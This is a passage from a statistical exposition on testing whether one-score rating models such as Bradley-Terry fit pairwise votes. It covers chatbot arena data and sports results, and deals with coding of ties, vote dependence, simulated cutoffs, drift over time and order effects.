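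A vote of "both are bad" gives no reason to prefer either chatbot, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a public data set of 128,287 comparisons among 53 models, codes it as 0, the same as a loss. A tie counts as 0.5. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, 15% of the votes on them are "both bad", and the analyst counts wins for whichever chatbot is listed first. Each then wins 42.5% of the comparisons that list it first. The two rates add up to 85% instead of 100%, so with enough votes the test rejects the one-score model because of the coding alone. Dropping these votes or treating them as ties is safer.

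The analyst also has to decide whether to pool votes from the two presentation orders. Makur and Singh kept the orders separate when they tested chatbot votes, so a preference for the first answer counts as misfit in their results. An analyst who only wants to know whether each chatbot has one score can pool the orders if each pair has equal numbers of votes in both. In the earlier example, where A wins 63% from the left and 57% from the right, pooling gives 61.8% instead of 60% if A was on the left in 80% of the votes, and such errors may not cancel around a loop.

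In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that when language models act as judges, win rates averaged over both orders no longer follow the logistic curve. Near equal quality, the slope is multiplied by 1 − D², where D is the judge's rate of choosing the first of two equally good answers minus its rate of choosing the second. A judge that picks the first answer 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, which cuts the slope to 36% of its true value. With the 63% and 57% above, D is about 0.06 and the slope shrinks by less than half a percent. Pooling both orders is therefore safe for voters with a small bias but not for strongly biased automated judges.

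Repeated votes by one person can make the test reject a true model. According to Arena (2025), when a session continues after a vote, the site picks two new chatbots and gives both the winning answer as context. About 70% of all votes in the data were the first of their session, and the longest session had 118 votes. Every vote counts towards the scores.

Suppose each person votes three times on the same pair, with a correlation of 0.1 between any two of those votes. The variance of the pair's win rate is then 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2 times what it would be if the votes were independent. With three chatbots, a chi-square test at the 5% level rejects a true model about 7% of the time. With 20 chatbots, the test has 171 degrees of freedom and rejects a true model 53% of the time, because the excess variance adds up over all pairs. The variance inflation should be smaller in a large arena that picks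 pairs at random, since one person seldom sees the same pair three times. It could be larger in an in-house evaluation with a few chatbots and a few hired raters.

Keeping only the first vote of each session removes the dependence within sessions but discards about 30% of the votes. If the data identify voters, keeping one vote per person for each pair of models is better still. Filters for anomalous voters are not a substitute for this. LMSYS tested its filter on 25 anomalous and 25 normal users that the team had identified by hand. At the stricter of two settings, the filter caught 13 of the anomalous users and wrongly flagged one normal user.

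For their chatbot test, Makur and Singh used at most 200 votes per pair and discarded pairs with fewer than 30. A cap makes the counts more even, but it should keep a random sample of each pair's votes, because the earliest ones may come from a different period than other pairs' votes. A minimum can hide misfit, because discarding a pair also removes every loop that includes it. It can also remove new chatbots. The minimum of 1,000 votes in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies to each chatbot, not to each pair. A chatbot with 1,000 votes spread evenly over 99 opponents has about 10 per pair, so a minimum of 30 per pair would discard them all.

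### Setting the cutoff

The distribution of T under a true model depends on the scores, the comparison graph and the number of votes on each pair, so there is no standard table for it. Makur and Singh find the cutoff by simulation:

1. Draw a random score for each model, uniformly between −b and b, and shift the scores so that they add up to zero. They set b to half of F⁻¹(0.98), so that no favourite wins more than 98% of the time.
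2. Simulate as many votes on each ordered pair as the real data contain, with win probability F(w_i − w_j).
3. Compute T from the simulated votes exactly as for the real ones, including the split into halves.
4. Repeat this 400 times and take the 95th percentile of the values as the cutoff.

The test rejects the model if T from the real votes is above the cutoff. With 400 simulated data sets, only 20 values lie above the 95th percentile, so the cutoff is uncertain. Makur and Singh use the 92.5th and 97th percentiles as its error bars, which correspond to false alarm rates of 7.5% and 3%. More simulations would reduce this uncertainty and take little time, since each of their experiments, with up to 60 models, took less than five minutes on an ordinary processor.

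They also checked whether the random scores affect the result. In one check, they replaced the uniform scores with two clusters, giving half of the models scores between −0.7 and −0.4 and the other half the negatives of those scores. The cutoffs barely changed. In another check, with 15 to 45 models and 10 votes per ordered pair, the type I error over 400 trials stayed close to 5%.

Leaderboards are a harder case than the published checks because their chatbots are more closely matched. Under BTL, the uniform scores span 676 Elo points and the two clusters are about 190 points apart, while first and 22nd place in the November ranking differ by 39. Votes vary most when chatbots are equally good, and so does T. For 20 chatbots with 100 votes per ordered pair in each half of the data, a normal approximation puts the 95th percentile of T at about 0.13 for the uniform scores and 0.17 for equal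 ones. If the approximation is right, the lower cutoff would reject BTL about 14% of the time when it is true and all 20 chatbots are equal.

A parametric bootstrap avoids the problem. It replaces the random scores in step 1 with the scores fitted to the real votes and leaves the other steps unchanged, so the simulated chatbots are about as closely matched as the real ones. Noise in the fitted scores spreads them slightly too far apart, but this matters little when each chatbot has many votes.

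Makur and Singh (2024) propose a permutation method for the BTL model that shuffles the real votes and needs no simulated scores. For each pair of models, the analyst pools the votes from both presentation orders and randomly reassigns them to the two orders, which removes any position effect. Next, the analyst finds and reverses loops. Starting at a random model A, the analyst randomly draws one of the votes involving A. If the opponent B won, the analyst moves to B and draws one of B's votes. Otherwise, the analyst draws again from A's votes. This continues until the path returns to A.

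Suppose B beat A, C beat B, and A beat C. The analyst reverses these three votes, so that A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. By the cycle condition, both sets of results are equally probable under BTL. Each model still has one win and one loss from the loop, so BTL scores fitted to all the votes do not change. But repeated reversals gradually remove any surplus of votes that run round a loop in one direction. The rejection threshold is the 95th percentile of T over many rounds of shuffling the votes this way.

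Makur and Singh tested the permutation method in simulations with 10 to 100 models, running 200 rounds per data set, each with one order shuffle and n loop reversals. On data from true BTL models, its cutoffs closely matched those of the simulated-quantile method. On data that did not follow a BTL model, its cutoffs stayed about the same, which suggests that the shuffling removed the misfit. The two methods also agreed on cricket and American football results. The permutation method still lacks a full theory, and it does not work for the Thurstone model, whose loops follow a different condition.

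These methods all simulate or shuffle votes as if the votes were independent, so the analyst has to deal with dependence when preparing the data.

### Calculating the smallest detectable misfit

As a shortcut, Makur and Singh suggest a cutoff of about 0.75n/k for a complete graph with equal numbers of votes, and about 0.4n/k for a grid in which each model meets four others. They define k in their theory as the votes per ordered pair in each half of the data, but in their experiments as all the votes on an ordered pair. The values of 0.13 and 0.17 calculated above fit the shortcut only under the first definition, so the figures below use that one.

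With n = 20 and k = 100, the cutoff is 0.15. T sums squared gaps over 380 ordered pairs, so the cutoff corresponds to a root-mean-square misfit of √(0.15/380), or about 2 percentage points per pair.

| k | Total votes, 20 models | Cutoff for T | Root-mean-square misfit at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,600 | 1.5 | 6.3 points |
| 100 | 76,000 | 0.15 | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 760,000 | 0.015 | 0.6 points |
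| 10,000 | 7.6 million | 0.0015 | 0.2 points |

The test detects misfits of these sizes somewhat more than half the time. With 20 equally good models and k = 100, the misfit has to be about 2.3 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

Like the chi-square test, this test can miss a few pairs that fit badly. If the three chatbots from the running example are among 20 and the rest fit perfectly, the root-mean-square misfit is only 0.6 points, and it takes roughly 760,000 votes to have about an even chance of detecting it.

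No simple model describes human preferences exactly, so with enough votes the test will reject any of them. With 7.6 million votes, it can reject BTL over a misfit of 0.2 percentage points, such as a predicted win rate of 60.0% where the true rate is 60.2%. A misfit that small makes no difference to someone choosing a chatbot, but it could matter for the order of places seven to ten in the November ranking, which are almost level. Whether a misfit is trivial therefore depends on what the scores are used for, and cannot be judged from a p-value alone.

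The analyst should therefore report the size of the misfit with the verdict. A simple estimate subtracts the average T of the simulated data sets from the real T, divides by the number of ordered pairs and takes the square root. Suppose the real T is 0.25 and the simulated average is 0.05, with 20 closely matched models and k = 100. The estimated misfit is √(0.20/380), or 2.3 points. T has a standard error of about 0.09 here, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.9 to 3.1 points. If the test does not reject, the analyst should report the smallest misfit it would have detected with 80% power.

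### Finding the source of the misfit

To find which chatbots fit badly, the analyst can divide the difference between recorded and expected wins for each pair by its standard error. Fitting the scores to the same votes makes these differences smaller. When every pair has the same number of votes and the chatbots are closely matched, it multiplies their variance by 1 − 2/n, where n is the number of chatbots. In the three-chatbot table with 200 votes per pair, each difference of 9.6 votes, or 4.8 percentage points, is about 1.4 standard errors without correcting for this and 2.5 with the correction. The corrected value agrees with the square root of Pearson's statistic, which is 2.46 for a statistic of 6.06.

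Loop sums check the cycle condition directly. For BTL, the variance of a trio's loop sum is the sum of 1/(Np(1 − p)) over the three pairs, where N is the number of votes on a pair and p is its win rate. In the same table, the loop sum is 0.634 with a standard error of 0.258, so it is again about 2.5 standard errors from zero.

When an analyst checks many pairs or trios, some will show large values by chance. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and nine or ten of them will look significant at the 5% level even if the one-score model is true. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 3.65 for the pairs and 4.09 for the 1,140 trios. This is stricter than necessary for trios because they overlap. The analyst can instead record the largest loop sum, in standard errors, from each data set simulated for the cutoff, and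 use the 95th percentile of those maxima as the threshold.

Either way, with 400 votes on each of the 190 pairs, a single pair must be off by almost 9 percentage points to exceed the threshold. The overall test can reject the model even if no pair exceeds it, because small misfits on many pairs add up.

Loop sums are better than pair residuals at finding cycles. With 400 votes per pair, the trio from the running example has a loop sum 3.5 standard errors from zero, while its pair residuals are only about 2 standard errors from zero in a field of 20. Pair residuals are better at finding a single unusual pair. For example, voters may hardly be able to tell apart two chatbots from the same company, so their win rate is closer to 50% than their scores imply. Such a pair also shifts the loop sums of all 18 trios that contain it, which helps to identify it. Any pair or trio found in this way still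 needs a test on new votes, because the old ones were used to select it.

The value of T depends on which votes go into which half, so Makur and Singh recompute it for many random splits and use the share of values above the cutoff as an estimate of the test's power. But the splits are not independent tests, because they all contain the same votes. If A happened to do unusually well against B in this sample, that luck affects every split. By a rough calculation, when the model is true, about a quarter of the variance of T is common to all splits of a data set. On average 5% of splits then exceed the cutoff, but in about one data set in forty, more than a fifth of them do. The share above the cutoff is therefore not a p-value.

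A valid alternative is to average T over many splits and compare the result with averages computed the same way from simulated data sets. Averaging removes most of the noise from splitting, and the average has about half the standard deviation of a single T. In one of Makur and Singh's simulations, a version of the test without splitting made fewer errors than the version with it.

### Checklist

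1. Write down the rules for draws, "both bad" votes, presentation order, repeated votes and pairs with few votes before computing T.
2. Keep one vote per person and pair where the data allow it, or else the first vote of each session.
3. Check which loops remain in the comparison graph after the exclusions.
4. Simulate the cutoff from the fitted scores, with the real vote counts and the same coding of draws.
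5. Report the root-mean-square misfit with the verdict, or the smallest misfit detectable with 80% power if the test does not reject.
6. Correct the search for bad pairs and trios for the number examined, and confirm any finding on new votes.

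## Checking for change over time

All the procedures so far pool the votes on a pair, whatever their dates. If a competitor's strength changes while the votes come in, the BTL model can hold for each day's votes and still fail for the pooled votes.

### How drift turns into misfit

In a hypothetical example, three competitors, A, B and C, meet over two periods. B and C are always equally good. A's score is one unit above theirs in period 1 and one unit below in period 2, so A beats either of them 73.1% of the time in period 1 and 26.9% in period 2. The BTL model holds exactly in each period, but the pooled win rates depend on when each pair met.

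| Pair | Period 1 | Period 2 | Pooled, if A meets B only in period 1 and C only in period 2 | Pooled, if A meets both equally in both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 73.1% | 26.9% | 73.1% | 50% |
| B against C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A against C | 73.1% | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50% |

If A declines while B and C stay equally strong, and A meets B early and C late, the votes put A well ahead of B, B level with C, and C well ahead of A. The log-odds around the loop add up to 2, or 347 Elo points, about three times as much as in the running example. The chi-square test needs only about 27 votes per pair to detect this 80% of the time, compared with 260 in the running example. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the fitted scores put C 110 Elo points above B, even though the two are equally strong, because C met A only after A's decline.

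If A faces both opponents equally often in both periods, every pooled rate is 50% and the test doesn't detect the change, however many votes there are. The statistic also tends to be too small, for the same reason as in Mosteller's baseball data.

Suppose A's score drops by d, and a share f of A's votes against B and a share g of its votes against C date from before the drop. For moderate changes, the loop sum is about d(f − g). A drop of 100 Elo points gives a loop sum of 100 points if A met B only before the drop and C only after it, but about 20 points if f is 60% and g is 40%.

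Even when each pair's votes are split equally between the early and late periods, a small misfit can remain, because averaging win rates is not the same as averaging scores. Suppose C is one unit weaker than B, and A again moves from one unit above B to one unit below. A and B are level in the pooled votes and B beats C 73.1% of the time, so BTL predicts that A will also beat C 73.1% of the time. The pooled rate is 69.0%, a gap of 4.1 percentage points. If A moves by only 0.3 units either way, the gap shrinks to 0.4 points. Drift therefore causes large misfit mainly when some pairs were compared earlier than others.

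### Sports records over growing spans

Sports teams change their players every year, so their records are a good place to look for drift. Makur and Singh tested basketball in their 2025 paper, and American football and one-day international cricket in their 2024 paper. For each sport, they started with the most recent games and gradually added earlier years.

| Sport | Teams | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
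| Basketball (NBA) | the 12 with the most games | 2002 to 2022 | BTL and Thurstone fit short spans; the test increasingly rejects both on longer ones |
| American football (NFL) | the 15 with the longest history against each other | 2001 to 2016 | BTL fits short spans; the test rejects it on long ones |
| One-day cricket | the 8 that met most often, home and away | 1999 to 2017 | the test rejects BTL on most spans |

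Makur and Singh find the football result reasonable because skills can change a lot over so many years. The result is consistent with that explanation but does not establish it, because a longer span also contains more games, which give the test more power. Even if the misfit never changed over time, the test would miss it with a few seasons of data and detect it with many.

Home advantage is such a misfit. Suppose all 12 basketball teams are equally good and each wins 60% of its home games. A score model predicts 50%, so it is off by 10 percentage points for every ordered pair. NBA teams play roughly one and a half games per ordered pair and season. By the shortcut for the cutoff given earlier, the test then has an even chance of detecting a misfit of 15 points after four seasons, 10 points after nine and 7 points after twenty. It would usually accept the model on four seasons and reject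 it on twenty, even if no team's skill had changed at all. (On a single season the test is almost useless. Its formula skips any ordered pair with fewer than three games, and an NBA team hosts another at most twice in the regular season.)

A fairer design would use two samples with the same number of games per pair, one from a few adjacent seasons and one from the whole twenty years. A higher value of the statistic in the twenty-year sample would point to drift, because home advantage and permanent cycles affect both samples alike.

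In cricket, drift and home advantage are mixed together. Makur and Singh left out draws and matches on neutral ground, and counted home and away games separately. They attribute the misfit partly to home advantage, which is clear in the table of win rates, but they do not calculate how much it contributes.

Their permutation method, described earlier, could supply the figure. Shuffling only between home and away games removes home advantage but leaves drift and cycles in place. The drop in the statistic after this shuffle therefore measures home advantage, and the further drop after the loop reversals measures the rest. In one of their simulations, competitors deviated from BTL in the same way in both orders, and the home-and-away shuffle alone left the statistic about as high as before.

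Singh and Davidov test each basketball season separately, so drift between seasons cannot explain their rejections. Their analysis covers all 30 NBA teams from 2015–16 to 2024–25, excluding the season that the pandemic disrupted, and uses points margins instead of wins. Eight of the nine p-values are below 0.0002, and the ninth, for 2023–24, is 0.045. Injuries and trades can still change a team within a season.

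Singh and Davidov then asked whether the same teams cause the misfit every year. For each season, they removed teams until no three remained in which A had won at least half its games against B, B against C, and C against A. They call the removed teams cyclical, and there were 12 of them in 2023–24. A cyclical team had a 51% chance of being cyclical again the next season, compared with 39% for other teams. These rates imply that about 44% of teams are cyclical in the long run, so a team that is cyclical one season is only slightly more likely than average to be cyclical the next.

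The overlap between seasons is just as weak. On average, 31% of the teams that are cyclical in at least one of two seasons are cyclical in both, compared with about 28% for two random sets of the same size. Singh and Davidov also used the cyclical teams from one season as the suspected cyclical teams in a test on the next. The test rejected at the 5% level in less than a third of bootstrap samples for six of the eight pairs of seasons.

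The league thus continues to have cycles from season to season, but the teams in them change. Some of this change may be noise, since teams meet only a few times a season and an even split counts towards a cycle. If the change is real, cycles from different seasons partly cancel when the seasons are pooled, which makes them a less likely cause of the rejections on long spans than drift or home advantage.

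BTL is often rejected for other games too, but the rejections are not always evidence of change over time. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) rejected a BTL model with constant scores for seven games, including chess, tennis and StarCraft, with every p-value below 0.0001. They divided the games at random into two parts, estimated each player's score from one part, and added the two players' scores as extra predictors for the other part. The refitted model can already account for any effect of the difference between these scores, so only their sum can improve the fit. The test can therefore reject BTL when the first-listed player has an advantage that varies with the level of play, as when White's edge in chess is larger among strong players. The paper also reports, from separate evidence, that players' skills change.

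### Separating drift from permanent misfit

An obvious check is to divide the votes into short windows and test each one. If BTL fails on the pooled votes but holds in every window, drift is a natural explanation. But a window has fewer votes than the whole, so it may pass only for lack of power. Adding up the test statistics of all windows recovers much of that power, and the likelihood-ratio test makes the addition exact. The analyst fits three models:

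1. Constant scores: one set of BTL scores for all windows.
2. Window scores: a separate set of BTL scores for each window.
3. Free rates: a separate win rate for every pair in every window.

The likelihood-ratio statistic for testing constant scores against free rates is the sum of two parts. The first compares constant scores with window scores and measures drift. With n competitors and W windows, it has (W − 1)(n − 1) degrees of freedom if the comparison graph is connected in each window. The second compares window scores with free rates and measures misfit within windows. Its degrees of freedom are the total number of independent loops in the comparison graphs across all windows.

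In the two-period example, suppose every pair has 100 votes in each period and the recorded rates equal the true ones. The ordinary test on pooled votes then gives a statistic of zero. The drift part is 88.8 on 2 degrees of freedom, which is very strong evidence of change, and the part for misfit within windows is zero.

This check does not work if A meets B only in period 1 and C only in period 2. Each period then has votes on at most two pairs, which cannot form a loop, so BTL fits each period perfectly. A permanent cycle, in which A always beats B 73.1% of the time and C always beats A 73.1% of the time, would produce the same votes on the same dates as a change in skill. No statistical method can use these data to distinguish the two. Doing so requires votes on A against B in period 2, or on A against C in period 1.

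Even with better data, the drift part can increase when no win rate has changed. If there is a permanent cycle, the best-fitting scores depend on how many votes each pair has, so they can move when the schedule changes. To rule this out, the analyst randomly reassigns the dates among each pair's votes, recalculates the drift part, and repeats this several hundred times. If every pair's win rate is constant, the shuffled votes are as probable as the real ones, with or without cycles. A real drift part above the 95th percentile of the shuffled values is therefore evidence that win rates changed. If votes from the same day or the same person are correlated, the analyst should shuffle them in blocks.

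Comparing each model's scores in different windows can show which model changed. Scores are fixed only up to an additive constant, so they need a common reference, such as the average score of a group of models present in both windows. If a model in the reference group has changed, all the others seem to move the opposite way. A group of models whose weights stay fixed is therefore the best choice.

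Detecting a change in a chatbot's score between two time windows takes many votes. With 1,000 votes in a window, against closely matched opponents whose scores are well known, the score has a standard error of about 11 Elo points. It must then change by about 44 points between two such windows to give an 80% chance of detecting the change. That is more than the 39-point gap between first and 22nd place in the November ranking. With 10,000 votes per window, a change of 14 points gives the same chance.

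### A time-varying BTL model

Windows treat change as a series of jumps. A time-varying, or dynamic, BTL model instead gives each competitor a curve w_i(t), so that

P(i beats j at time t) = 1/(1 + e^(−(w_i(t) − w_j(t)))).

Some rule must connect the scores at neighbouring dates, since there are rarely enough votes on one day to estimate them separately. According to *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020), Fahrmeir and Tutz used a state-space model for sports results in 1994, in which the scores follow a random process over time. Bayesian versions followed, and *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) links the model to the Glicko rating system. The 2023 paper also describes a simpler approach, which obtains the scores at one date by maximising a likelihood that gives more weight to votes close to that date. It works as follows:

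1. Choose a date t and a bandwidth h, for example one month.
2. Give each vote a weight that falls with its distance from t. With a bell-shaped weight, a vote at time s counts exp(−(s − t)²/(2h²)).
3. Add up the weighted wins and weighted votes for each pair, and fit BTL scores to these totals as if they were ordinary counts.
4. Repeat for other dates to trace out each competitor's curve.
5. Try several bandwidths and keep the one that best predicts votes left out of the fit.

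With bell-shaped weights and a steady flow of votes, a fit with bandwidth h is about as precise as pooling the votes from a period of length 3.5h, or three and a half months for a one-month bandwidth. A wider bandwidth reduces the noise but blurs sudden changes. Suppose A drops from +1 to −1 overnight, as in the example, and meets its opponents evenly. One bandwidth after the drop, 16% of the weight still falls on votes from before it, so the fitted score is −0.65 instead of −1, an error of 60 Elo points. If a chatbot's operator replaces the underlying model on a known date, treating the two versions as separate competitors is better than smoothing across the change.

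Karlé and Tyagi (2021), in *Dynamic Ranking with the BTL Model*, also combine votes from neighbouring dates, assuming that win rates change smoothly. They use the random walk described earlier instead of maximising a likelihood. Under BTL, the long-run share of time the walker spends at competitor i is proportional to e^(w_i). *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (2025) also sorts the competitors into groups while ranking them.

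The 2020 paper gives guarantees for its estimates even when the BTL model is false. This makes the method safer, but it also means that smooth, plausible curves don't prove the model holds. To test the model, the analyst adds up the predicted win probabilities over the actual dates of each pair's votes and compares the total with the recorded wins. The analyst sets the cutoff by simulating votes from the fitted curves on the same dates and smoothing each simulated data set in the same way. If the misfit disappears once the scores can vary, changing scores are enough to explain it. Any remaining misfit suggests cycles, position effects or another failure of the model.

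### What can change on a chatbot leaderboard

A fixed set of weights does not gain or lose skill as a basketball team does, so the sports results apply only partly to chatbots. Drift on a leaderboard has to come from the service that runs the model, the questions or the voters. This drift matters because the usual fit ignores dates. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that LMArena's current code assumes that models are static and gives old and new votes equal weight.

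A company can keep a model's name while changing the model itself, or the software and instructions around it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in 189 hosted models at ten providers over more than four months. Every hour they sent each model the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the first token (a word or piece of a word) of its answer. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages over adjacent sets of 24 requests and flags only large differences.

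The survey flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 of the hosted models. The rate averaged 0.86 changes per model per year and ranged from none for OpenAI's 19 models to 2.2 at Fireworks. All but three of the changes affected models with open weights, which many users would expect to be the most stable. A flagged change may not affect the quality of the answers, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. The survey does not cover Anthropic's or Google's own services because the method works only with providers that reveal token probabilities.

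Chatbots with web search can also change their answers without any update. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compares the scores that chatbots repeatedly gave the same political items in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. The scores drifted over a month, but mostly by less than the chatbots differed from one another. Mistral's scores drifted most, which the paper attributes to a change of system. Because these are political judgments, they show that hosted chatbots change within weeks, but not whether arena voters would come to prefer them more or less. No published study seems to have compared detected changes in a hosted model with its arena win rate.

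*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines how voters' judgements changed over time when the models did not. It analyses 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, keeping only pairs of dated versions or open-weight models and excluding names that can point to a changing model. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from all causes combined. The share also rose when the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher in their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023.

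Among votes that pick a winner, which are the ones that matter for the BTL model, the stronger model's share did not change in 2024 (95% interval −1.9 to +1.9 points over 7.4 months). Voters became harder to please, but they did not change which model they preferred. This is good evidence against a general drift in win rates, but the result is an average over pairs, so a model could still have gained against some opponents and lost against others.

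The stronger model's share was less stable in 2023. It fell by up to 9.4 percentage points in the first months, and from December onwards it was 4 to 6 percentage points below its May 2023 level. A fall from 71.5% to 66.5% would shrink a lead of 160 Elo points to 119. Chen and colleagues had few votes from 2023, and those covered a small set of early models, but the figures are a reason not to pool these votes with later ones.

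As voters grow stricter, the way votes are coded can also create drift. Suppose the stronger model in a pair always wins 66.5% of the decisive votes, while the share of votes that are decisive falls from 71% to 57%, about as much as it fell in 2024. If each remaining vote counts as half a win for each model, the stronger model's win rate drops from 61.7% to 59.4%, and its lead from 83 Elo points to 66. If those votes are left out, its lead stays at 119 points. Counting "both are bad" votes as ties may be harmless over a few weeks, but dropping them is better over a year.

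The mix of questions matters because win rates depend on the subject and the language. In the earlier example, A beats B 88% of the time on programming and 32% on writing. If the share of programming questions rises from 50% to 60% while the chatbots and the voters' tastes stay the same, A's overall win rate rises from 60% to 65.6%, and its lead grows from 70 Elo points to 112.

Chen and colleagues checked whether changes in the questions explained the rise in "both are bad" votes. Controlling for language, subject, difficulty and features of the conversation reduced the rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. They did not measure how much the changing mix of questions shifted the win rates of particular pairs of models. There also seems to be no such measurement for the period since August 2024, during which Arena began to turn ordinary conversations into battles.

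Finally, the pool of opponents changes as companies release new models and Arena retires old ones. Under BTL this doesn't change the true score differences, but it determines when each pair meets. The average rating of the models in Arena's battles rose by 245 Elo points between May 2023 and August 2024. By the end, models rated above every model present at the start made 80% of the appearances. Half of the votes Chen and colleagues analysed were on pairs that received all their votes within about two months.

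A model that stays on the site for a year therefore meets one set of opponents early and another late, as A does with B and C in the two-period example. If new questions or a change in the service reduce its strength by 30 Elo points between the two sets, the loop sum is also about 30 points. The drift in the sports examples might suggest a much larger sum. Detecting a 30-point sum 80% of the time requires about 3,200 votes on each of the three pairs.

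Pairs of fixed models that stay on the site can help identify the cause of a change. If one hosted model's share of decisive votes changes while the shares within fixed pairs hold steady over the same weeks, the service behind that model is the likely cause. If the shares within fixed pairs also change, the questions or the voters have probably changed. To separate those two causes, the analyst can repeat the comparison within one type of question or follow the same voters over time.

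## Reading the results on chatbot votes

Several published tests reject the one-score model for human votes on chatbots. The misfit they detect is small, about two percentage points on a typical pair, and most of it has no established cause.

### From five chatbots to 21

Makur and Singh sorted the chatbots in LMSYS's votes by how often each appeared. They tested the first five, then the first seven, and so on up to 21, with both the BTL and the Thurstone curve. They used 30 to 200 votes per pair, kept the two presentation orders separate and computed T for many random splits of the votes.

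About 10% of the splits gave a T above the cutoff in the small sets, compared with about 60% with 21 chatbots. Makur and Singh conclude that the Thurstone model fits the nine most frequently compared chatbots (not the nine best) well, but that the deviations from it are significant with 21 chatbots. They also conclude that a rating system with several tiers should use groups of about nine.

The rejection at 21 is probably sound. By the rough calculation earlier for splits of a single data set, a true model would produce a share of 60% in fewer than one data set in a thousand, and a share of 10% or more in about one in seven.

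The advice about groups of nine has much less support, because the test becomes more sensitive as the set grows. T covers 20 ordered pairs with five chatbots, 72 with nine and 420 with 21. Suppose the misfit is 1.9 percentage points per pair in every set, and each ordered pair has 200 votes. For closely matched chatbots, a normal approximation then puts T above the cutoff in about 12% of splits with five chatbots, 20% with nine and 60% with 21. That is close to the published pattern, so the results are compatible with a misfit that does not grow at all. (If the cap of 200 covers both orders together, a misfit of 2.7 points gives the same shares.)

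The number nine also depends on the cap on votes per pair. With 500 votes per pair, the test would be about as sensitive on nine chatbots as it is on 21 with 200. The chatbots compared most often are the most likely to have that many votes, but the cap discards the extra votes.

Larger sets may still fit worse for a different reason. Chatbots further down the list have appeared less often, in many cases because they were on the site for a shorter time or in another period. The comparison graphs of the larger sets lacked a few links, so some of these chatbots were rarely, if ever, compared directly. Their comparisons with common opponents would have taken place at different dates, and any drift between those dates would worsen the fit.

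Presentation order could account for the whole result. If voters pick the first of two equally good answers 51.9% of the time, every ordered pair is off by 1.9 points, even without cycles or drift. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a data set of human judgments, has a gap of similar size. The second answer won more often than the first by 5.1 percentage points, which puts each position about 2.5 points from even. Position may not explain all of that gap, because stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Running the chatbot test again with the two orders pooled would show how much of the misfit comes from order.

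### A test without order effects

In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang and colleagues removed order effects before testing by tossing a coin for each match to decide whether to swap the two competitors and flip the result. They rejected BTL on all eight data sets: the seven games mentioned earlier and 1,493,621 arena votes on 129 chatbots.

As with chess and tennis, they built two extra predictors from a random half of the votes and checked whether adding them improved a BTL model's fit to the other half. They doubled the gain in log-likelihood and compared it with a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, scaled up by a factor of 1.25 because the BTL model estimates so many scores.

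For most of the games, Tang and colleagues used the two players' scores from the first half as predictors. These did not lead to a rejection on the arena votes, so they constructed a different pair. They gave each chatbot two numbers, u and v, chosen so that u_i v_j − u_j v_i predicted the log-odds of i beating j in the first half. Unlike a difference of scores, this formula can represent a rock-paper-scissors pattern. They then used the products u_i v_j and u_j v_i as the predictors for the second half.

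The statistic was 73.1. The paper reports a p-value of 0.001, but 73.1 on two degrees of freedom gives a p-value below one in a trillion, even after the stretching. Trying new predictors after the first ones failed gives the test a second chance to reject, but the test still rejects if either p-value is doubled to allow for this.

A more serious complication is that the arena's sampler uses past results to choose pairs, so votes in one half of the data can carry information about results in the other. Tang and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only past results to form the predictors, which were each chatbot's running Elo rating just before the vote. The test statistics were 872 and 819 at two settings of the rating's step size. However, running ratings also follow changes over time, so this version of the test can reject a single score per chatbot because of drift alone.

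### Why richer models predict no better

Tang and colleagues also compared how well different rating systems predict each result from all earlier ones. They used log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the system gave to the actual result. Lower is better, and always giving both sides a probability of 0.5 scores 0.6931. The table compares the arena with Hearthstone, a card game in which some types of deck are good against particular others.

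| Rating system | What it estimates | Arena votes | Hearthstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | one score each | 0.6607 | 0.6898 |
| Glicko | a score and its uncertainty | 0.6602 | 0.6893 |
| TrueSkill | the same, with a normal curve | 0.6611 | 0.6894 |
| Vector scores | eight numbers each | 0.6611 | 0.6847 |
| Pairwise rates | one win rate per pair | 0.6619 | 0.6853 |

The two richer systems beat Elo by about 0.005 on Hearthstone but do slightly worse than Elo on the arena votes. A shortage of data does not explain this, since the arena has five times as many votes per chatbot as Hearthstone has games per deck. Tang and colleagues also fitted both kinds of model to all the votes at once and found that the best vector scores were hardly better than the best single scores.

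This is consistent with the rejection. A statistic of 73.1 is twice the total gain in log-likelihood over about 747,000 votes, so the gain per vote is about 0.00005. That is an eighth of the difference between Elo and vector scores in the table, and corresponds to a shift in win rates of about half a percentage point. With so many votes, the test can detect a gain that is far too small to make a visible difference to predictions.

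The two added predictors capture only one pattern, so the total misfit may be larger. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) contains figures that can be used to estimate it. The paper covers 1.14 million decisive votes on 2,650 pairs of models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Pearson's statistic divided by its degrees of freedom was 1.71. If the one-score model were true and the votes were independent, this ratio would be 1, give or take 0.03. The excess corresponds to a misfit of about 1.9 percentage points on a typical vote, the same size as the misfit that would explain Makur and Singh's shares.

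Knowing the true win rate of every pair could then lower the log loss by only about 0.0008, or a tenth of a percent. The pairwise system has to estimate thousands of rates from the votes, and its errors raise the log loss by more than that.

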